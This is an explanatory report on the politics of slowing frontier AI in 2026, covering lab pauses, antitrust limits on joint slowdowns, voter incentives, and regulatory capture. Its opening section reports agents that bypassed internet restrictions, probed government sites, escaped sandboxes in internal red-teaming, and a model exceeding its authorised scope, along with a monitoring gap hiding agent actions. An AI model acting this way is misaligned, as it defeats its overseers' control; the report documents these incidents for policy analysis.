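| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | A safety review after its own models' intrusions | Several weeks for the training |
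| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet on September 20 | 11 days; work resumed on October 1, but not on the model involved |
| OpenAI, reported September 28 | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI shelved the release instead of setting a fixed pause |

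Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. The details of OpenAI's August pause come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The August 28 restart date comes from OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its own pause on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came from the Wall Street Journal, via Reuters.

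In its own report, OpenAI attributed the September pause to an agent that was supposed to have no internet access but found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause is easy to confuse with another set of incidents because OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

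Help Net Security reported that these measures caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's frontier research, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

In Gan's model of three competing developers, a developer would accept a two-week delay only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about four percentage points. OpenAI may have thought its pause reduced the risk enough to justify the delay, or competition may be weaker than Gan assumed. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid the further lawsuits and lost customers that another break-in would have brought. The pause is also hard to explain with a model in which whoever is behind cuts safety to catch up, because OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic at the time, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

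The pauses did not fix every problem. In August OpenAI expected staff to stop suspicious activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In September the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reports that Sydney von Arx, founder of the safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or just patch the problem and restart as soon as possible.

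Besides closing the one gap, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training, by its own count 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. However, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

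### Asking for a limit on everyone

By the end of July, OpenAI researchers were among the signers of the petition "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared a rapid AI takeoff to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said more cautiously that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

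In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

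Amodei argued for slowing down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what many agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have been pointless, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

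A company may sincerely want such a limit and still refuse to slow down alone because, as in Gan's model, it would lose its place in the race unless the others slowed down too.

A market leader might also support a limit out of self-interest. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. If every company must slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the rules would burden newcomers. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion, but 50% from one earning $100 million. This objection is weaker if the rules apply only at the frontier, since a small company would not have to comply until it had nearly caught up.

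In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei also described one way competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

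Companies compete fiercely for researchers, so this could work for practices that researchers value and can observe. But Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up everyone else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the benefit doesn't justify the speedup, because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He also doubts that recruits' explanations prove much, since candidates may praise a practice to show that they fit in.

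### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Competition law lets a company slow down alone, but an agreement between rivals to slow down together could be illegal. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

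US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, so the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects on competition, under the "rule of reason". If two developers agreed not to release a stronger model for six months, a court might see this as limiting output. Customers who paid more as a result could sue for three times their losses.

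A court might strike down the agreement even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing was dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

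Joint research is easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to delay products. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) discusses shared safety tests, exchanges of information and pooled resources, and warns that fear of prosecution may deter companies even from beneficial cooperation. Proposals in Lawfare include a legal safe harbour and official guidance that good-faith safety research will fall under the rule of reason. Such guidance would not bind courts, though, and might not cover agreements to delay products.

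Antitrust law therefore favours what the companies did, which was to pause separately and ask the government for common rules. Competitors are allowed to lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. Antitrust law could also serve as an excuse for a company that does not want to slow down. One test of a company's sincerity would be whether it asks the Justice Department, which gives advance opinions on planned agreements, to review a specific proposal for a joint pause.

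### Conscience, regulation or embarrassment

The timing fits the view that developers react to harm once it is public. Anthropic weakened its pledge in February, before the intrusions became known, and both companies paused work after them. All the interruptions in the table concerned agents that might break into computers or exceed their instructions, the danger that had just been in the news. None was a response to the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

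Public harm does not fully explain these decisions. The August pause was partly a response to OpenAI's own finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The agent that reached a chatbot in September had harmed nobody, and OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. Altman explained that the company had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This suggests conscience, or at least a working safety policy, but a company that feared the story would leak would say the same thing.

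OpenAI may also have paused because it feared regulation, since a voluntary pause may persuade lawmakers that they don't need to impose one. Condon reports that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing developers to slow down. But in the same week as the September pause, President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", so OpenAI had little reason to expect a federal order. State governments and courts were a more serious threat.

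Another, simpler explanation is commercial. A developer whose agents can escape from its research systems has a security problem of its own, and would want to fix it even if no outsider were at risk. This would explain why OpenAI resumed once it had fixed the flaws it found, without waiting for rivals to slow down or for outsiders to confirm the fixes.

A long pause over a danger that outsiders did not know about would be better evidence of conscience, especially if a rival overtook the developer in the meantime. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, since it was reportedly prompted by an internal test rather than an accident, but the company was already under heavy scrutiny. If developers pause mainly because they fear regulation, pauses should become rarer when the threat of new laws recedes. Pauses meant mainly to avoid embarrassment should follow publicised accidents and stop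 when attention fades.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders could better judge that claim if they had figures for each decision and records of what executives expected to lose at the time. Lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI may reveal similar records, because courts can order companies to hand over internal messages.

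## Why might governments fail to act even if no company lobbied them?

Several developers asked for common rules in 2026 because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Even without lobbying, a government that wanted to provide such rules would face obstacles. Preventing a disaster may win few votes, and a later government can break its predecessor's promises. Officials often know less about the technology than the companies do, and committees compete for control of the issue.

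### Voters who reward relief but not prevention

The best-known evidence on voters and prevention comes from floods, storms and droughts. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied about 3,100 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For the three years before each election, they separately added up federal spending in each county on relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county's vote with its votes in other elections, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better when the county had received more money.

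Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness had no measurable effect on the vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote.

Preparedness spending did reduce damage, though. A 1% increase in spending cut damage in the next election cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the increase saved $49.4 million and cost only $6.7 million, a saving of about $7.37 per dollar spent. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, and after allowing for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra estimate the total saving at about $15 per dollar. This is an average for the projects the government chose, so the next project would probably save less.

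Voters rewarded disaster relief rather than preparedness, and federal spending moved the same way. Relief spending over the three years before an election rose from $5.00 per person for the 1988 election to $68.18 for the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53, excluding firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but their results are evidence against the most obvious kind of short-sightedness. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. Who got the money mattered more. Direct payments to individuals won votes, while relief to local governments, for example to clear debris, won none. Nearly all preparedness spending buys things a whole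 community shares, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness payments made to individuals.

Protection against dangerous AI is also a shared benefit. An excellent government laboratory for testing AI models would help protect people without giving any of them money, unlike compensation for workers who had lost their jobs to AI.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the idea that voters don't want prevention. In two large national surveys, most Americans supported more spending on prevention even at the cost of higher taxes, preferred it to relief, and favoured hypothetical candidates who had pursued it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster, but seldom hear about prevention. They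 also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. A study described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) likewise attributed opposition to preparedness to a lack of information rather than a lack of experience with disasters.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because survey respondents are told what a candidate has done about prevention and voters in an election usually aren't. Either way, a politician gains little by spending money on prevention, but if the reason is that voters don't know about it, publicity could help, and there is some evidence that it does. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Relative to 1996, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did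 1.9% better in those counties in 2000 than in others. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

Taxpayers pay for levees, while developers would bear most of the direct cost of a rule requiring them to test their AI models, so voters may find AI safety cheaper to support than flood protection. On the other hand, a politician who neglects a levee can still win votes by providing relief after the flood, whereas the worst AI disasters might leave nobody to receive it.

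### Dangers too rare to learn from

Even well-informed voters find it hard to judge how well officials guard against rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of striking in any year. A president who does nothing about it has a 96% chance of getting through a four-year term without it. If ten presidents in a row did nothing, there would still be a two-in-three chance that none of them faced the disaster. A president who did prepare would usually have spent money with no visible benefit.

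*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) gives its name to the neglect of rare catastrophes. In the better-known tragedy of the commons, many people each have a reason to overuse something they share, such as a fishery. Societies can learn from experience to stop this, because fishermen see their catches shrink and have time to agree on quotas. Wiener argues that people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes because of both psychological habits and political forces.

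How much voters can learn from experience with AI depends on the harm. Scams and break-ins happen often enough to show which precautions work, but voters cannot learn by trial and error from a system that permanently escapes human control. Smaller incidents might serve as warnings, as Hurricane Katrina did for Californians. In January 2005, experts had called flood protection in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb," but voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control only in 2006, after Katrina had flooded New Orleans. Most voters in Los Angeles County supported the measure, although most of the work would not protect them.

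Public attention to a risk may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### What voters wanted in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 at first seem like a counterexample, because many voters cared about AI and wanted the government to act even though AI had not caused a catastrophe.

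The figures below come from polls and election results. One poll is a January survey of 1,800 people by the Alliance for American Manufacturing (2026), an advocacy group. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites the Annenberg polls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) and NDTV Profit report the election results and an NBC exit poll.

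| Poll or vote | Result | Concern it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| January survey | 77% agreed that AI "should be regulated to protect people and their rights" | AI in general |
| January survey | 69% worried that AI could hurt manufacturing jobs | Jobs |
| Annenberg polls | Opposition to data centres rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer | Local costs |
| City votes, November | 43 cities voted to restrict data centres | Local costs |
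| NBC exit poll, November | Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good | AI in general |
| NBC exit poll, November | More than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice | A mixture |

None of these questions separates fear of catastrophe from other complaints. People can also easily agree with a rule that protects "people and their rights" when the question mentions no cost. In the same survey, 67% of respondents thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI and manufacturing. A voter could hold both views and still oppose any rule that slowed American developers.

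Opponents of data centres have more concrete complaints. According to PBS, local critics say the buildings are noisy, lower the value of nearby homes, use a lot of water and raise electricity bills. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* links the anger to the cost of living and to wider fears about lost jobs and a loss of human agency. These complaints fit Healy and Malhotra's results well, because a higher electricity bill, like a relief cheque, affects particular households directly.

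Restricting data centres is also a poor substitute for regulating models. A developer that cannot build in one city may build in another, and the model it trains there will be no safer. A developer that paid for its own power station would satisfy a voter who wants lower electricity bills, but this would not reduce the risk of biological weapons or loss of control.

Broader dangers from AI did come up in the campaign. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. NDTV Profit attributes the public's growing concern partly to a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks during the year. The attacks may have made people worry about AI as Katrina made them worry about levees. If so, that worry could also fade unless there are more attacks, whereas people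 who complain about electricity costs get a new bill every month.

Politicians may act on AI safety even if voters don't distinguish it from their other fears about AI. A member of Congress who won by campaigning on data centres may see a vote for safety testing as another way to look tough on AI companies. The incoming House of Representatives will include legislators who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California, and they may try to turn general unease into specific rules. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters more than the industry's campaign money.

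Electoral pressure is weakest on a president who cannot run again. PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* reports that Donald Trump kept defending data centres while politicians from both parties backed away from them. He said he would "absolutely want" one if he were a mayor or governor, because of the jobs and tax revenue.

### Promises that the next government can break

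Even if voters consistently wanted prevention, an elected government could still reject a measure that would leave everyone better off, because it does not control what its successors will do.

A government can reject a worthwhile project even if no company lobbies against it, as an example from Besley and Coate shows. In this version, which uses invented figures, half of a country's people live on farms and half in cities. A flood barrier would cost everyone $3 now and later save each city dweller $10. The average saving is $5 a head, so the barrier is worth building. The farmers would gladly pay if the city dwellers later gave them half of the savings, because everyone would then receive $5 for $3. Without that transfer, the farmers would pay $3 and get nothing, so a politician who represents them would turn the barrier down.

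The city dwellers would have to make that payment through taxes after the next election, which each side has an even chance of winning. The farmers will collect the $5 only if their side wins, so they can expect an average of $2.50 for their $3, and their politician doesn't build the barrier. He would build it only if his side had more than a 60% chance of being in office when the savings arrived. Besley and Coate prove that a government sure of a like-minded successor would always make such an investment, so in their model the failure comes from elections that either side might win.

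Later generations are in a worse position than the city dwellers, because no politician represents them and they cannot yet offer anything. A government can charge them indirectly by borrowing for prevention and leaving them to repay the debt. That is a sensible way to pay for a flood barrier or more secure computer networks. In principle, the government could also borrow to compensate developers for delays, but today's voters might resent payments to rich companies even if later generations would repay the loan.

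In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) asks a general question about politics, of which the barrier example is one case. Coase's airline and its neighbours could reach the efficient outcome by bargaining, whoever had the legal right. If a political Coase theorem held, the same would be true of governments. Society would adopt the policies that produced the most, whoever held power, and the winners would compensate the losers.

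Acemoglu argues that the theorem fails because bargains need enforcement, and the state enforces most contracts. In his model, a ruler can seize whatever people produce openly. Suppose a farmer can grow crops worth 10 in an open field or 6 in a hidden one. If the ruler promised to take only 2, the farmer would keep 8 and both would gain. But after the harvest nobody could stop the ruler from taking all 10, so the farmer hides his crops and the ruler gets nothing. The ruler could instead give up power in return for a pension, but then he could not make the farmers pay it. Acemoglu calls this a double commitment problem.

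Both American parties might gain from an honest agency with the power to block dangerous AI models. But the party that creates it cannot stop a later administration from using it to punish unfriendly companies or reward friendly ones. The other party cannot credibly promise to use it fairly, so each may prefer a weak agency or none, even if both take the danger seriously.

Constitutions and concern for reputation can partly replace enforcement of a government's promises. A government that breaks one promise will find it harder to strike the next bargain. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups achieved better results when the rules gave them more ways to commit themselves, even if doing so required a transfer of power. But reputation depends on a continuing relationship. A government or company that gained lasting control over everyone else through advanced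 AI would no longer need their trust, and its earlier promises to share the benefits would be worth little.

How much these incentives matter for AI depends on when the danger arrives. If it is decades away, today's politicians will have left office and their successors will get the credit for preventing it. Amodei fears a destructive swarm of AI agents within 6 to 12 months, before the terms of almost all current governments end. A politician who believed him would have a selfish reason to act at once, but very little time to find out what to do.

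### Laws that take longer than models

A government may also fail to act because its members honestly disagree about the danger. Acemoglu doubts that honest disagreement explains the worst policies in history. North and South Korea had about the same income per person in 1950, but by the end of the century the South's was ten times the North's. He argues that the North's leaders could see their policies were failing and kept them because they benefited. There is no comparable record for advanced AI, so two well-meaning officials can look at the same test results and reach opposite conclusions.

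The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. More than 100 experts worked on their assessment, which appeared 13 months after the previous edition. Laws take even longer. A law that took two years to get from first draft to first inspection would apply to models that nobody had built when drafting began.

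Legislators can allow for changes in AI by regulating results and leaving the details to an agency. A law that requires developers to convince an agency that a model is safe can last much longer than one that prescribes a particular test, which becomes obsolete when models learn to pass it. But it lasts only if the agency has staff who can judge developers' arguments. Many people with that skill work for developers, which can usually pay them more than a government can.

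Governments currently depend heavily on what companies tell them. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated their safety policies in 2025, and a few jurisdictions began turning some of these voluntary practices into legal requirements. In a foreword to the assessment, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk are "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks. In Congress, the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to help work out what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. Lau and colleagues report that it will draw on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community, which Congress would need less if it had enough experts of its own.

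Waiting for better evidence is sometimes right, and an example with invented figures shows when. A safety rule would cost $20 billion a year. A certain kind of AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will do $400 billion of harm each year without the rule and none with it. After one year, everyone will know whether it is dangerous.

| Policy | Expected cost over ten years |
|---|---|
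| Adopt the rule now, and repeal it after a year if there is no danger | $38 billion |
| Wait a year, and adopt the rule only if there is danger | $58 billion |
| Adopt the rule now and never repeal it | $200 billion |
| Never adopt the rule | $400 billion |

Acting now is the best policy if the government can reverse the rule later, but much worse than waiting if it cannot. If the evidence took three years to arrive, the reversible rule would cost $74 billion and waiting would cost $134 billion, so slow evidence is a reason to act sooner. But if the chance of danger were only 2%, waiting would be better, since the rule would cost $20 billion a year to prevent $8 billion of expected harm. These figures leave out irreparable harm, and a danger that could kill everyone might do so before the government had proof of it.

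The example supports laws that expire unless the legislature renews them, but the problem of broken promises calls for laws that last. A developer will not build expensive testing facilities for a rule that may lapse in two years, and a party that made concessions to get the rule will have received very little in return. One compromise would be to fix the duty to prove safety for a long period and let the tests and thresholds expire quickly. The legislature would then keep its promise about who must prove safety, and could still revise the tests and thresholds as it learns more.

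### Who is in charge

AI affects cybersecurity, weapons, jobs, electricity and trade, which different committees and agencies handle. In November 2026, several of them were dealing with just one issue, the sale of AI chips to China. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published export licensing records, while the Senate Banking Committee prepared to question the head of the chip company Nvidia.

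One remedy is a single committee for AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who was due to become speaker of the House in January 2027, declined to rule out a select panel, a special committee on one subject. In November, some incoming committee leaders were trying to stop such a panel because it would take subjects away from them, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on December 1 Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader instead of him. Schumer had not said whether he supported the plan.

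A committee leader may think that AI is dangerous and still resist a new panel on it, because giving up control of a subject means losing publicity and influence. This is a small externality inside the legislature, since the leader bears the whole loss while everyone shares the benefit of better laws. Leaders also have a reasonable argument for resisting, because existing committees have experienced staff and the power to write laws, which select panels often lack.

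Divided authority does the most harm when every body has to agree. Suppose a bill must pass four committees, each with an independent 70% chance of approving it. The bill then has only a 24% chance of passing all four. A federal AI law must also pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need.

Divided authority can help when any one body can act alone. If four agencies could each stop a dangerous release, and each had only a 30% chance of noticing the danger, the chance that at least one noticed would be 76%. They would also stop more harmless releases by mistake than a single agency would. Both calculations assume more independence than is likely, since committees follow the same party leaders and agencies may rely on the same information from developers.

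American states come closer to this second arrangement, because each can pass a law without waiting for the others. The Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and many of their candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. The first new state laws may therefore deal with problems that voters can see from their own homes.

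## Has the AI industry captured the people who regulate it?

Governments can neglect AI safety without encouragement from the industry. But the industry does try to influence them, and it has far more money and technical knowledge than most of its critics. Regulatory capture requires more than influence. The industry must have turned the rules to its advantage at the public's expense. AI companies and their investors clearly have influence in the United States. It is harder to show that they have captured their regulators, partly because there are still few binding AI rules and partly because the companies want different things.

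### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of people

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often defeat large ones in politics. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $100 million each and would be worth $3 to each of 340 million Americans. The rule would be worth having, because its benefits would total about $1 billion and its costs $500 million. But each developer has a reason to spend up to $100 million to stop it, while a citizen would lose more than $3 worth of time by reading the bill.

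Citizens could pool their money to campaign for the rule, but the campaign is a public good, so most would leave others to pay for it. Developers are also tempted to let others pay, but less so. If a $10 million campaign would defeat the rule, any one of them could fund it alone and still come out $90 million ahead.

Olson thought that scattered interests could sometimes win. A large group can organise if its members get something that outsiders don't, such as a trade union's legal help. One rich person who cares about a cause can also pay for it alone. In the case of AI, wealthy people who worry about its dangers have helped to pay for the campaign for stricter rules.

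### What an industry wants from its regulator

George Stigler built a theory of regulation on this imbalance in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something industries demand and politicians supply. An industry offers votes and campaign money in return for things only a government can provide, such as subsidies, fixed prices and limits on new competitors. Stigler concluded that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938.

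In Stigler's theory, companies want strict rules because they keep rivals out. A licence that only the largest AI developers could afford would fit this theory. But an industry can also gain by weakening rules, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. An example would be a testing law that exempts whatever the developers already sell.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), added the problem of information. Their model has a legislature, an agency and a firm. At first only the firm knows its costs, and the agency's job is to find them out. If the agency discovers that the costs are low but doesn't tell the legislature, the firm makes extra profit, so the firm is willing to reward the agency's silence, perhaps with the prospect of a well-paid job.

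Their model concerns the prices and costs of regulated monopolies, but the same reasoning applies to safety. In this example with invented figures, a precaution would prevent $80 million of harm and is equally likely to cost the developer $40 million or $100 million. The law requires the precaution only if the agency proves that it costs less than $80 million.

- An honest agency requires the precaution only when it is cheap, so society gains $20 million on average.
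- An agency that keeps quiet never requires it, so society gains nothing.
- A law that requires the precaution whatever it costs brings an average gain of $10 million.

A legislature should let the agency decide if it trusts the agency, and impose the cruder rule if it expects officials to stay silent, even though that rule wastes $20 million half of the time. It could also reward officials for incriminating findings. But if a job with the developer is worth $2 million to an official, the reward has to be at least that large, and governments rarely pay such bonuses.

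Laffont and Tirole assume that an agency can learn the truth at least some of the time. An AI agency without enough expert staff might seldom learn it, and would then behave exactly like a captured agency even though nobody had corrupted it.

### How to tell capture from persuasion

A regulator may side with a company simply because the company is right. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter therefore set a demanding standard for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must show:

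- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone could dispute it with evidence;
- that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted;
- that the industry intended this change and worked to bring it about.

Carpenter and the historian David Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still better than none.

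Leaded petrol shows how hard the standard is to meet, even for a harm that turned out to be enormous. In the 1920s General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey promoted a lead additive that stopped engines from knocking. Five workers died after making it at a Standard Oil refinery in 1924. The US Surgeon General held a conference the next year, where several doctors warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. His expert committee, which had about seven months to investigate, found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further publicly funded research.

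Instead, companies that made or sold the additive funded most of the important research for the next four decades. The leading researcher, Robert Kehoe, was also medical adviser to the company that sold it. In 1959 the Public Health Service accepted the industry's request to put more lead in petrol. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre.

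The committee's decision not to ban the additive does not clearly pass Carpenter's test. The companies wanted that decision, but honest experts could have missed a slow poison in seven months. The decisions of later decades come much closer to passing. The committee had said the public needed continued research by the government. Instead, the companies supplied their own research, and officials relied on it when they allowed more lead.

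The industry was also less united than it looked. General Motors had helped to create the problem, but by 1970 it wanted unleaded petrol because lead ruined the catalytic converters it planned to fit to its cars.

### Interviews, news reports and public comments

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the first of three recent studies of the AI industry's influence. It draws on 17 interviews held in early 2024 with experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers discuss and how they see it, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13, and influence over academics in 10.

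The interviewees described several ways that AI companies set the policy agenda. Companies tell policymakers that regulation would hand victory to China. They publish their own safety policies, which then become the starting point for laws. They also steer discussions towards engineering details, which they know better than anyone else. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

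Most interviewees nevertheless did not believe that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that rules would be weak or absent. Only three discussed the use of rules against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said that developers had little to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars. The first argument is now out of date because the leading developers have large businesses to defend.

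Interviews can uncover lobbying that leaves no public record, but these interviewees were not a random sample, and the list may have prompted them to mention things they otherwise wouldn't have. Fifteen of the 17 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, which is good evidence that people close to the process notice it but doesn't show how often it has changed a law.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They took 25 from a collection that experts had compiled while discussing the subject, and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage of AI regulation around three international summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Two researchers read each article for 27 "mechanisms" of capture and found 249 instances. The most common justification for them in the articles was that regulation stifles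 innovation.

The choice of articles made a large difference to the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but in 3% of those from Reuters. The coding also required a lot of judgment. Before they discussed their disagreements, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35.

A more basic problem is that many of the mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter's test. They include breaking existing laws, exaggerating what a technology can do and complaining of unfair treatment. Infringing copyright, for example, does not in itself steer a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure the extent of capture or its effect on policy. Their total is best read as a count of tactics that journalists have reported.

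The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026), analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. According to one theory of capture, companies overwhelm agencies with technical material that nobody else can match. If this happened through public comments, companies should have cited more evidence than other commenters.

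In comments of equal length, civil society groups and universities gave more than twice as many citations as businesses, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal and government sources much more often than their members did. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture.

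This is useful evidence against one route to capture, but it has gaps. The researchers compared comments of equal length, so their results would not show an advantage that a company gained by writing far longer ones. They also left out attached reports, where a company might put most of its technical material. They could not test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to one. Earlier research they cite found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields.

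None of the three studies compares a policy with what it would have been without the industry's pressure, so none can meet Carpenter's second requirement. Comparing successive drafts of a policy would come closer. Birhane and colleagues cite a claim that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped to draft, grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. To call this capture, someone would still have to show that the companies' pressure caused the changes and that the changes harmed the public.

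### Lobbyists and former officials

Lobbying statistics are a better measure of industry's efforts to influence policy than of its success. Wei and colleagues cite the advocacy group Public Citizen's finding that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them. In the same year, 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

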